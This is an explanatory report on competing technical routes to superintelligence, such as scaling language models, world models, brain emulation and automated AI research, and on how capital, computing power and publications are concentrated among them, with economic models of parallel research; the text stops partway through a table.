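# How laboratories and funders choose among technical paths to superintelligence

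## The competing routes to advanced AI and who chooses among them

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Hardly any company then stated it as a goal. Several now do, and their researchers disagree about how to achieve it.

A route is a technical approach that its backers expect to lead to human-level AI or beyond. The best-funded route by far is to keep enlarging and training large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Other routes start from video, trial and error, formal logic or the brain. Most routes draw on the same limited money, advanced chips and experienced researchers. AI laboratories, venture investors, governments and foundations make most of the decisions about how much each route gets, and no route has yet reached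 the goal.

### How training a language model works

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. Most leading models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention mechanism helps the network identify which words in a passage matter most for interpreting the others.

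The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean text from across the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position in the text. The training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. In symbols, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Each term is near zero where the model gave the true token a high probability, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which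 can continue a passage on almost any subject but has not been trained to answer requests.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. At first the rewards came mostly from people, who marked the answers they preferred. Developers now also use tasks that a computer can check. In a programming exercise, for example, the model writes attempts, software runs each one against a set of tests, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to a pass more probable. Mathematics problems with known answers work the same way. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview on the news site Transformer, credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what models know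 still comes from pretraining. When training ends, the weights stop changing and every user gets the same network.

Critics object to nearly every part of this recipe, including its reliance on text, token-by-token prediction, dependence on human examples, and frozen weights. The route a researcher backs depends largely on which of these features they consider a fatal flaw.

### Bostrom's five paths

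Bostrom wrote before any of this existed in its present form, and he considered a wider range of paths. The online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* sets out the five in his book: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the enhancement of biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. The number of paths made him more confident that one of them would lead to superintelligence.

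Enhancement, interfaces and organisations all start from living people. Enhancement would work mainly through genetics, for instance through many rounds of embryo selection within a single human generation. An interface would link a brain to a computer through an implant. A large network of people might become superintelligent as a whole if it had better communication, incentives and ways of pooling what its members know. According to *SRG 4*, the study guide's next instalment, Bostrom thought implants unlikely to suffice because they carry substantial health risks, the senses are already hard to beat at getting information into the brain, and the brain would probably remain a bottleneck anyway. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he called enhancement perhaps the most attractive path, but an indirect one. No biological cortex,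 however enhanced, could match the ultimate limits of machine hardware, so smarter people would mainly build the machines sooner, though they would first need time to grow up.

Whole brain emulation is the more serious rival. It means using a detailed scan to reproduce in software how a particular brain works. This requires technology for scanning the brain and translating the scans into a model, and hardware to run the model. Bostrom's article describes this as very demanding engineering that needs no deep theoretical breakthrough, which is attractive when nobody has a theory of intelligence.

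Brain emulation technology has advanced, though from a low base. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes complete wiring maps of adult fruit flies and a fall in the cost of reconstructing one neuron, from an estimated $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording what neurons do lags behind mapping how they connect. No method has yet captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at the resolution of single spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to signal. Wiring alone does not determine many of a model's parameters.

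Costs for mammals remain very high. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust, a British health foundation, estimated in 2023 that human proofreading of a mouse brain map would cost $7–21 billion, on top of $200–300 million for imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the field, uses $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human map. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so meeting that threshold would require the cost to fall to little more than $1 per neuron.

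Technical difficulty explains part of the funding gap, and commerce explains much of the rest. Companies have something to sell at every stage of developing language models. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, puts annual revenue at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of billions of dollars, and the funding of the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general models, at nearly $400 billion. By contrast, a half-finished brain map has scientific value but few buyers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

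AI researchers had never thought much of whole brain emulation. Bostrom and Vincent Müller once asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* guide, emulation got 0% among the most-cited authors in AI and 46% among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a self-selected group with a taste for unusual approaches.

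### The routes within artificial intelligence

The artificial-intelligence path has divided since 2014. Radical Ventures lists six approaches that new companies are pursuing, along with the flaw in current models that each is meant to fix. The firm has invested in several of these companies, including World Labs, Decart and Inherent, so its descriptions are best read as the backers' case.

Scaling means improving models by increasing computing power, data and model size within a known method. OpenAI committed to scaling while it was still unproven, going from 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3. Backers of scaling think today's models lack nothing fundamental. They attribute unreliability on long tasks and gaps in knowledge to too little training, and expect both to shrink as they have before. The intellectual support comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose "Bitter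 Lesson" holds that general methods with large amounts of computation usually beat attempts to build in human insight. What counts as scaling has broadened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, has moved on and now argues that the field is back in an "age of research". His company, Safe Superintelligence, has published no roadmap.

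World models are systems that predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Their backers argue that text teaches too little about cause and effect, and that a model needs video, sensor data or physical interaction to learn what happens when something moves. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is one company taking this approach. Many current world models generate images. Google's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into an interactive scene, frame by frame, but the publication Transformer notes that the scenes stay consistent for only a few minutes and that agents can do little in them beyond walking and jumping. World Labs has conceded that such generators, including its own, show what a viewer would see without modelling what is there.

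#### LeCun's joint-embedding architecture

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that generating pictures is the wrong target. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he described language models as essentially a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence and argued for models that predict the results of actions, because a machine can use them to plan. His company, AMI Labs, builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. In a statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company argues that generative prediction works for language but suits real-world sensor data poorly, since much of that data is unpredictable. A model that generates every frame uses computation on details such as flickering light and shifting backgrounds. JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the next frame that omits such details.

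*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a compact version that shows how the parts fit together. An encoder converts a video frame oₜ into a short list of numbers, zₜ. A predictor takes zₜ and an action aₜ and outputs ẑₜ₊₁, its estimate of the list for the next frame. Training reduces the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², and the system never generates an image.

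Because the encoder is trained together with the predictor, it can make every prediction perfect by giving every frame the same list of numbers. This failure, called collapse, makes the model useless. Earlier systems avoided it by using an encoder that was already trained, or by adding several terms to the training objective, which then needed careful tuning. Maes and colleagues add a single term that favors lists that spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The method checks the spread by projecting the lists onto 1,024 random directions and testing each projection for normality, a test that identical lists fail.

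The system then plans by search. It encodes an image of the goal as z_g, samples many action sequences, runs each through the predictor for H steps, and scores it by the distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². It keeps the best sequences, samples more near them, and repeats. Because prediction errors accumulate over longer horizons, the system carries out only the first few actions of the best plan before observing the scene again and replanning.

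With 15 million parameters, LeWorldModel trains on one graphics chip in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders. On a block-pushing task, its success rate was 18% higher than that of its closest predecessor. It was tested in small simulations, such as a two-room maze and a two-jointed arm, so the results are good evidence that the training method is stable but little evidence about general intelligence. Meta's larger V-JEPA 2 has controlled a real robot, though it is still slow for practical work. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a comparable system that generates pixels.

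Prediction is also only one part of LeCun's proposal. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules, including a cost module that scores outcomes, an actor that looks for good actions, and a configurator that prepares the other modules for each task.

#### Experience, memory and logic

Reinforcement learning from experience means learning mainly by trial, error and reward, with little or no human-written data. Its proponents argue that a model trained on human text can only recombine what people already know. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the idea. He points to AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned several board games without studying human play and beat Stockfish, the chess engine grandmasters train against. Language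 model developers use reinforcement learning to refine knowledge a model gained in pretraining, but Silver wants to use it to produce the knowledge itself.

LeCun (2022) objects on quantitative grounds, comparing in lecture slides how much a system can learn from one example. A reward carries a few bits of information, and only for some examples. A human label carries between 10 and 10,000 bits, while predicting the missing parts of a video provides millions. AlphaZero could learn from so little information per example because simulated games are easy to generate in large numbers and always end in a clear result. Few tasks outside games offer both advantages, so how widely Silver's method applies depends heavily on whether good simulators can provide them.

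In continual learning, a model keeps updating its weights after it is deployed. A language model can consult notes or earlier conversations, but its weights stay fixed after training ends. Core Automation is one company that wants models to update themselves from a stream of new experience. A long-standing difficulty with neural networks is that the weights that store a new lesson also store earlier ones, so careless updating erases the earlier lessons.

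Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit concepts and rules, of the kind that dominated AI research fifty years ago. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data but always has holes. He doubts that such a model alone can invent something truly new, and wants to give it a graph of concepts that it can revise as it works. The company's published example is weak evidence for this approach so far. Its platform proposed a strong, light, flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing, but when two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something that looked similar to their untrained eyes.

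Diffusion models start with a rough version of a whole block of text and refine it in repeated passes, instead of generating each token only after the ones before it. Radical Ventures cites Inception Labs as its example. The promised advantage is speed, so diffusion is unlikely to lead to superintelligence by itself, although a faster model can do more reasoning for the same money.

Another worry about token-by-token writing is that committing to an answer one piece at a time works poorly for problems where the whole answer must satisfy strict conditions. Energy-based models instead score complete candidate answers against those conditions and search for the one with the best score. Logical Intelligence works on these models. JEPA's planning step works the same way, with the distance to the goal as the score.

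Automating AI research addresses a bottleneck outside the model, the number and speed of human researchers. Companies such as Recursive want models to propose improvements to their own design, test them and build the successful ones into the next generation. Bostrom's book had already called this process recursive self-improvement and the modest system that might start it a "seed AI". If this route works, automated researchers could try world models, diffusion and the other approaches far faster than people can, so an early human choice among them would matter less.

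### Where the routes overlap

Research effort is hard to sort by route because frontier laboratories pursue several at once. They use reinforcement learning on every leading language model, and several also build world models. Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 to build large generative models that simulate the world. Meta later hired the head of that effort, and Microsoft is developing models that generate video game environments in real time. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures.

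The newcomers also combine methods. LeCun's plan joins a world model to a system that acts and learns from the consequences. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes work by Wang, LeCun and others on a model that adjusts while it plans, when an object turns out lighter than expected or the lighting changes. That work belongs to continual learning as much as to world models. The robotics paper *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) combines neurosymbolic methods with JEPA predictors, and Cao's neurosymbolic systems contain a language model.

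Language models may even contain world models of a sort. In 2022 researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained nonsensical routes.

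The labels companies give their work are weak evidence of where money goes. In March 2026, Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funds. The routes also share risks. Nearly all of them rely on training large neural networks on the same kinds of chip, so a general failure of deep learning or a shortage of chips would hurt most of them at once. Whole brain emulation is a partial exception because it is limited mainly by a lack of biological data.

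### The four kinds of decision-maker

Leaders of frontier laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most direct influence over which routes advance. They allocate research compute (the computing power used for experiments and training rather than for serving users), assign staff, and decide which methods go into the final training run that produces the released model. Their choices can reduce a favoured route to a supporting role. DeepMind built its early reputation largely on reinforcement learning agents, but Google's AI teams later rushed to catch up on language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

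Venture investors decide whether a route that the big laboratories neglect gets its own company. They fund neolabs, which are new, researcher-led companies that pursue a technical breakthrough, usually before they have a product. Investors can only choose among the ideas that researchers bring them. For example, Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes how Louis Castricato spent years studying language models at Brown University, concluded that the fundamental research was over, and left to found Overworld, a world-model company. According to Radical Ventures, computing takes well over half of a typical neolab's spending, and guaranteed access to chips over several years is now harder to get than capital. Chip and cloud companies therefore hold some of the investors' power. Nvidia, which sells the chips, is also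 the most active strategic investor in neolabs.

Governments fund university research and public computing facilities, and they set the terms on which everyone else gets computing power, data and labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that pretraining is especially sensitive to policies on computing power and training data, while data labelling and some kinds of fine-tuning depend on labour costs and cross-border contracting rules. Such rules can favour one route over another without anyone intending it. Tight limits on the use of copyrighted text would hinder language models but barely affect a system that learns from its own trials, while a limit on chips would affect both.

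Foundations have no shareholders, so they can pay for work that will yield no product for decades. They fund research as well as surveys and cost estimates that help other funders judge whether a route is worth entering. The Fieldcrest Foundation paid for the brain emulation report by Zanichelli and colleagues. They conclude that the field now needs reliable long-term funding for specialised start-ups and for focused research organisations, which build the large datasets and tools that a university laboratory cannot easily produce alone.

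## How concentrated the money and computing power are

Laboratories rarely disclose how much they spend on each technical path, so the evidence on concentration comes from what outsiders can count: the capital companies raise, the chips they use and the papers researchers publish. Language models account for a far larger share of the capital than of the papers.

### Capital

A mid-2026 survey by Radical Ventures found that frontier laboratories had raised nearly $400 billion, while neolabs pursuing general intelligence had raised $15 billion. Radical includes in the latter group world-model developers, teams that left frontier laboratories, and companies trying other new approaches. Neolabs of all kinds, more than 40 companies, had raised $40 billion. Radical has invested in several neolabs, so it has a motive to make them look substantial. If it has exaggerated their funding, the gap between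 them and the frontier laboratories is even wider than these figures show.

Frontier laboratories and general-intelligence neolabs together come to $415 billion, of which the neolabs have 3.6%. Economists often summarise a division like this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, H, equals 1 when one block has everything and 1/n when n blocks have equal amounts. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized blocks that would be just as concentrated. For these two blocks, H = 0.964² + 0.036², or about 0.93, and 1/H is about 1.075. An even split would give 2. Using the $40 billion figure for all neolabs raises their share to 9% and the equivalent number of blocks to 1.2, but that figure includes companies that aren't trying to build general intelligence.

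Neolabs have raised more since Radical's survey. Discovery Loop, led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, announced a $1.2 billion round in December 2026, with Radical as one of two lead backers (EconoTimes, *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*, 2026). Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train models with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). Mirendil also raised $1 billion, five months after its launch (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026). Noeri raised $110 million for self-improving AI (Dina, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, 2026). The four rounds total about $3.3 billion. That excludes Emulate, a world-model company that was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, *Former DeepMind world-model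 researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, 2026).

The frontier laboratories raised far more over the same months. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI had raised $15 billion in a new round by the middle of that month, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). If Anthropic's whole offering counts as new capital, the totals become about $496 billion for frontier laboratories and $18 billion for the neolabs, whose share is still 3.6%. These four rounds are not a complete count, but the neolabs would need another $8 billion to reach 5%.

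#### What the index misses

A figure of 1.075 would measure the diversity of routes accurately only if frontier laboratories spent everything on scaling language models and neolabs spent nothing on it. In practice both groups mix routes. The figure is too low to the extent that frontier laboratories fund other routes, and too high to the extent that neolabs fund scaling.

Some neolabs also build language models, so part of the $15 billion belongs in the language-model block. Other funding is impossible to classify. For example, Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in 2024, but it has not published a roadmap, so outsiders cannot tell which technical path its investors are funding. Moving companies like these into the language-model block would push the index even closer to 1.

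Frontier laboratories' own work on world models and new architectures matters more than the neolabs' work because their budgets are much larger. If frontier laboratories devoted 5% of their $400 billion to routes other than scaling, they would spend $20 billion, more than all the general-intelligence neolabs combined have raised. The true percentage is unknown, and this is the largest gap in the evidence on capital.

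Frontier laboratories also spend much of their capital on serving users rather than on research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, has broken down Anthropic's 2025 spending using company projections reported in the press. Of $9.7 billion, about $4.1 billion (42%) went on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing for customers, and the rest on staff and other costs. If the same fraction applied to the whole $400 billion, and neolabs spent all their money on research, the neolabs' share would rise to about 8%, and the frontier laboratories would still have more than nine-tenths of the money. This is a crude adjustment, since revenue also covers some of the spending and other laboratories divide theirs differently.

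### Computing power

Funds raised are a poor measure of how much money laboratories inside larger companies have. Google and Meta can pay for their AI laboratories from advertising profits, without a public funding round. Chips allow a fairer comparison, because every frontier laboratory needs them.

Developers use several kinds of chip, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because developers seldom disclose which chips they have, Epoch estimates this from electrical capacity, spending and data-centre records,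 and runs simulations that combine the uncertainties in each.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. They cover research, training and service to users together.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
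| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's figure is relatively reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business. DeepMind may well have had more computing power than OpenAI.

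Computing power is fairly evenly spread among these five companies. The median estimates give a Herfindahl index of about 0.22, equivalent to 4.5 companies of equal size. The figure of 1.075 is much lower than 4.5 because it counts approaches instead of companies. Several well-equipped companies compete fiercely, but all of them build large language models. This spread might reassure a regulator worried about monopoly, but not someone worried that the whole field has chosen the wrong method.

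The five laboratories together probably used less than half of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI accounted for about 10–15%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together for 15–20%. The total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and Epoch estimates that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were running.

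According to Epoch, the likely users of the remaining half include smaller language-model developers and companies running freely downloadable language models. Recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also use a great deal of computing power, as do image generation, biology and robotics. Some of this work overlaps with world models, but most of it has nothing to do with building general intelligence, so the remaining half is not a reserve for other routes to superintelligence.

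Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from companies like these, and a newer lab that needs a large cluster will often have to rent from the same companies.

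#### Spending in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That is more than the $40 billion that neolabs of all kinds had raised by mid-2026. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. If that split holds in 2026, OpenAI would spend about $25 billion on computing for research and development, more than the general-intelligence neolabs have raised in total, even counting the later rounds.

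Since Brockman testified, OpenAI has raised the long-run computing target it gives investors, from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). By December, its spending had accelerated enough that it expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, well above earlier forecasts, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports. Anthropic is catching up. Its spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

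OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world's total supply. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In its May newsletter, Epoch calculates that if the two companies started with a combined 20% share and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% of all AI computing power within five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and the extrapolation rests on only a couple of years of data. If the two companies did reach that share, their growth would depend on how fast the world can build chips and data centres, and a neolab would be bidding for the remaining capacity.

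Epoch's figures divide computing power by company rather than by technical route, so they don't show how much each route receives. DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents, for example, include whatever it uses for world models as well as for language models. The chip users explorer also covers only American developers so far, so it omits the leading Chinese laboratories.

### Published research

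Research papers give a closer look at methods, because authors have to say what they worked on. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos made the most detailed attempt to measure whether AI research has narrowed. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, an online archive where scientists share work before peer review. To find the AI papers, they started with about 89,000 in four categories devoted to AI and machine learning, then searched the other categories for papers with unusually many of the same technical terms.

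An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together in the papers' abstracts into 750 topics, such as medical scans and automated proofs. The researchers discarded 193 topics that were too general or too hard to interpret, and treated each paper as a mixture of the rest. This gave them pᵢ, the share of each year's research on topic i. They also calculated dᵢⱼ, the distance between topics i and j, which is small when the two often appear in the same papers.

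They measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version uses the Herfindahl index again, this time with topics in place of blocks of capital.
- Rao–Stirling diversity also takes distance into account. It adds up pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of different topics, so two large topics contribute little if they are nearly the same. If every pair were at distance 1, the sum would equal 1 − H.
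- Weitzman diversity arranges the topics in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches, and adds up the distances between branches. It ignores the size of topics. A field with nearly all its papers on one subject can still score well if a few small, unusual subjects survive.

Two measures of topic diversity in AI research, balance and Rao–Stirling, rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning began to spread into new applications, and then stagnated from 2017. A third, Weitzman diversity, grew earlier and levelled off sooner. These results mostly held with a different definition of AI papers, a different topic algorithm, and a sample with the same number of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end and the Weitzman measure was less consistent. Stagnation over the period is well supported, but an actual narrowing is less certain.

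Total diversity can also stay level while particular methods become less common. Topics associated with symbolic AI, the rule-based tradition behind today's neurosymbolic systems, made up a falling share of papers. The share for statistical methods outside deep learning also fell slightly. These declines are more direct evidence about technical paths than the diversity scores, which count advertising and medical imaging as different topics even when both use the same kind of neural network.

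#### Private firms

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author with all other papers. They drew random samples of 1,000 papers from each group so that the larger group would not look more diverse because of its size. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Firms concentrated on language, computer vision, online recommendations and the hardware that deep learning needs, and did less work on symbolic methods, health and ethics.

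A comparison of 188 organisations gives weaker evidence that companies do narrower research. After the researchers adjusted for how much each organisation published, companies were usually narrower, but only 5 of the 18 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level. Some prominent universities that collaborate heavily with industry, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, were also among the least diverse organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Smaller universities appear to have preserved more of the variety.

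Companies took part in far fewer papers than universities did, but papers with a company author received 26 citations on average, against 14 for the rest. The gap remained about twofold after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for year, topic and the number of institutions involved. They suggest that this influence could steer the whole field towards the companies' narrower interests. Their data cannot establish that, since companies may hire researchers whose work would have been widely cited anyway.

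Later work supports the finding about citations more clearly than the claim about steering. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more, are more insular in their own citations, and are more likely to cite recent work. A preference for citing recent work would make it harder for an old, unfashionable method to return, as neural networks once did. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews several studies that describe a narrowing of AI research, but it relies partly on Klinger and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence of that narrowing.

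#### After ChatGPT

The arXiv data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but newer studies cover the years since, using different methods. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the full texts of papers from 2015 to 2025 across five disciplines. The researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers, which is 0 when two papers use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate throughout the decade, slowing slightly after 2021. The researchers attribute the fall to the discipline converging on deep learning and generative AI.

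This can be consistent with the rising diversity that Klinger and colleagues found up to 2017, because the two studies measured different things. A growing field can spread into more topics while its papers share more vocabulary, because authors in every topic have adopted the same neural networks. Formatting may also explain some of the convergence, since computer science papers increasingly follow a standard order of sections. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed stock phrases from biomedical papers, much of the apparent loss of diversity in that field disappeared, but they did not make the same correction for computer science.

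Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", which was under 4% of that year's papers. By 2025, 3,720 of 19,800 papers did, or 19%. Reinforcement learning was the most common topic until large language models overtook it in 2024, though it continued to grow steadily. Neural machine translation, a major topic in language research before ChatGPT, stopped growing.

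Judging by their keywords, about a fifth of the papers in this count were about language models. The true share is probably higher, since a paper on robotics or medicine may rely on a language model without naming it in the title, but it is still far below the 96% of capital held by the frontier laboratories.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge next, using patterns in earlier publications. In tests on past data, 27% of the topics they selected this way went on to surge, twice the rate for topics in general. For 2026–2028, they selected reasoning, AI agents, models that combine text with images, retrieval of documents to support a model's answers, and world models. World models are the only rival to the main route on this list, since the other topics largely extend language models.

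Paper counts probably make research look more varied than the effort behind it. A small study of symbolic reasoning counts as one paper, and so does a report on a language model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The counts also leave out work on other routes that companies choose not to publish. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. A university group can publish papers on an unfashionable method for years, but few universities have the computing power to test it at the scale of a leading language model.

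## The mathematics of dividing effort among uncertain approaches

Giving nearly all the money to one approach can be reasonable. If language models were certain to lead to superintelligence and every other route were certain to fail, even 96% of the capital would be too little for them. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers of science have modeled how widely a community should spread its effort when nobody knows which approach will succeed. They mostly had aircraft, chemistry and medicine in mind, but their models apply to any field where several groups try different approaches to a hard problem.

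### Building several prototypes at once

The US Air Force's buying habits prompted one of the earliest treatments of parallel R&D. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) asked how many competing designs the Air Force should pay for in the early, cheap stages of a programme. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reproduces the figures from a later version of Nelson's argument.

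Suppose each prototype of a new fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, which has a probability of 40%, or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two, the chance that at least one is good rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and the expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The second prototype also cuts the expected time from 58 months to about 51. A third raises the expected cost, but it's still worth building if each month of delay costs $1 million.

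Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, building prototypes one after another and dropping each one that turns out poor. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes almost 66 months. The main advantage of parallel work is therefore speed. It makes sense when the result is valuable enough that waiting is expensive, and Scherer finds that the best number of parallel approaches rises with the value of success and falls as each approach becomes more likely to work.

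Nelson concluded that parallel development suits cases where the advance sought is large, the best design is very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Research on superintelligence clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. LeCun's small world model was cheap to train, but its results provide little evidence of how the method would perform with a thousand times the computing power. If only a large prototype is informative, testing an approach may cost almost as much as committing to it.

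The American atomic bomb project is the most famous example of parallel research. Officials supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb, at an estimated $100 million each, and took four into production. According to Scherer, the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable and officials cancelled its production plant eleven months later. If officials had backed only the favourite at the time, they could easily have chosen badly. However, the project had a wartime budget. Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how common parallel research is, though he thinks the best-known cases are probably not unusual.

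### Ten teams and two routes

The Air Force could order two prototypes because it made the decision alone. Nobody has that power over AI research as a whole, so the division of effort depends on the choices of many separate teams. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of sensible scientists would divide its effort well.

Kitcher, a philosopher, imagines chemists who want to discover the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays. If only model-building can reveal the structure, they never find it. Each chemist chose reasonably, but the community would have done better if a few of them had used the weaker method.

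In a small example, ten teams can each work on route A or route B. With n teams, route A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and route B with probability 0.2(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra team halves the gap between a route's chance of success and its ceiling, which is 60% for A and 20% for B. The routes succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are their separate chances.

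| Teams on A and B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds | Payoff per team on A | Payoff per team on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 0.599 | 0.100 | 0.639 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
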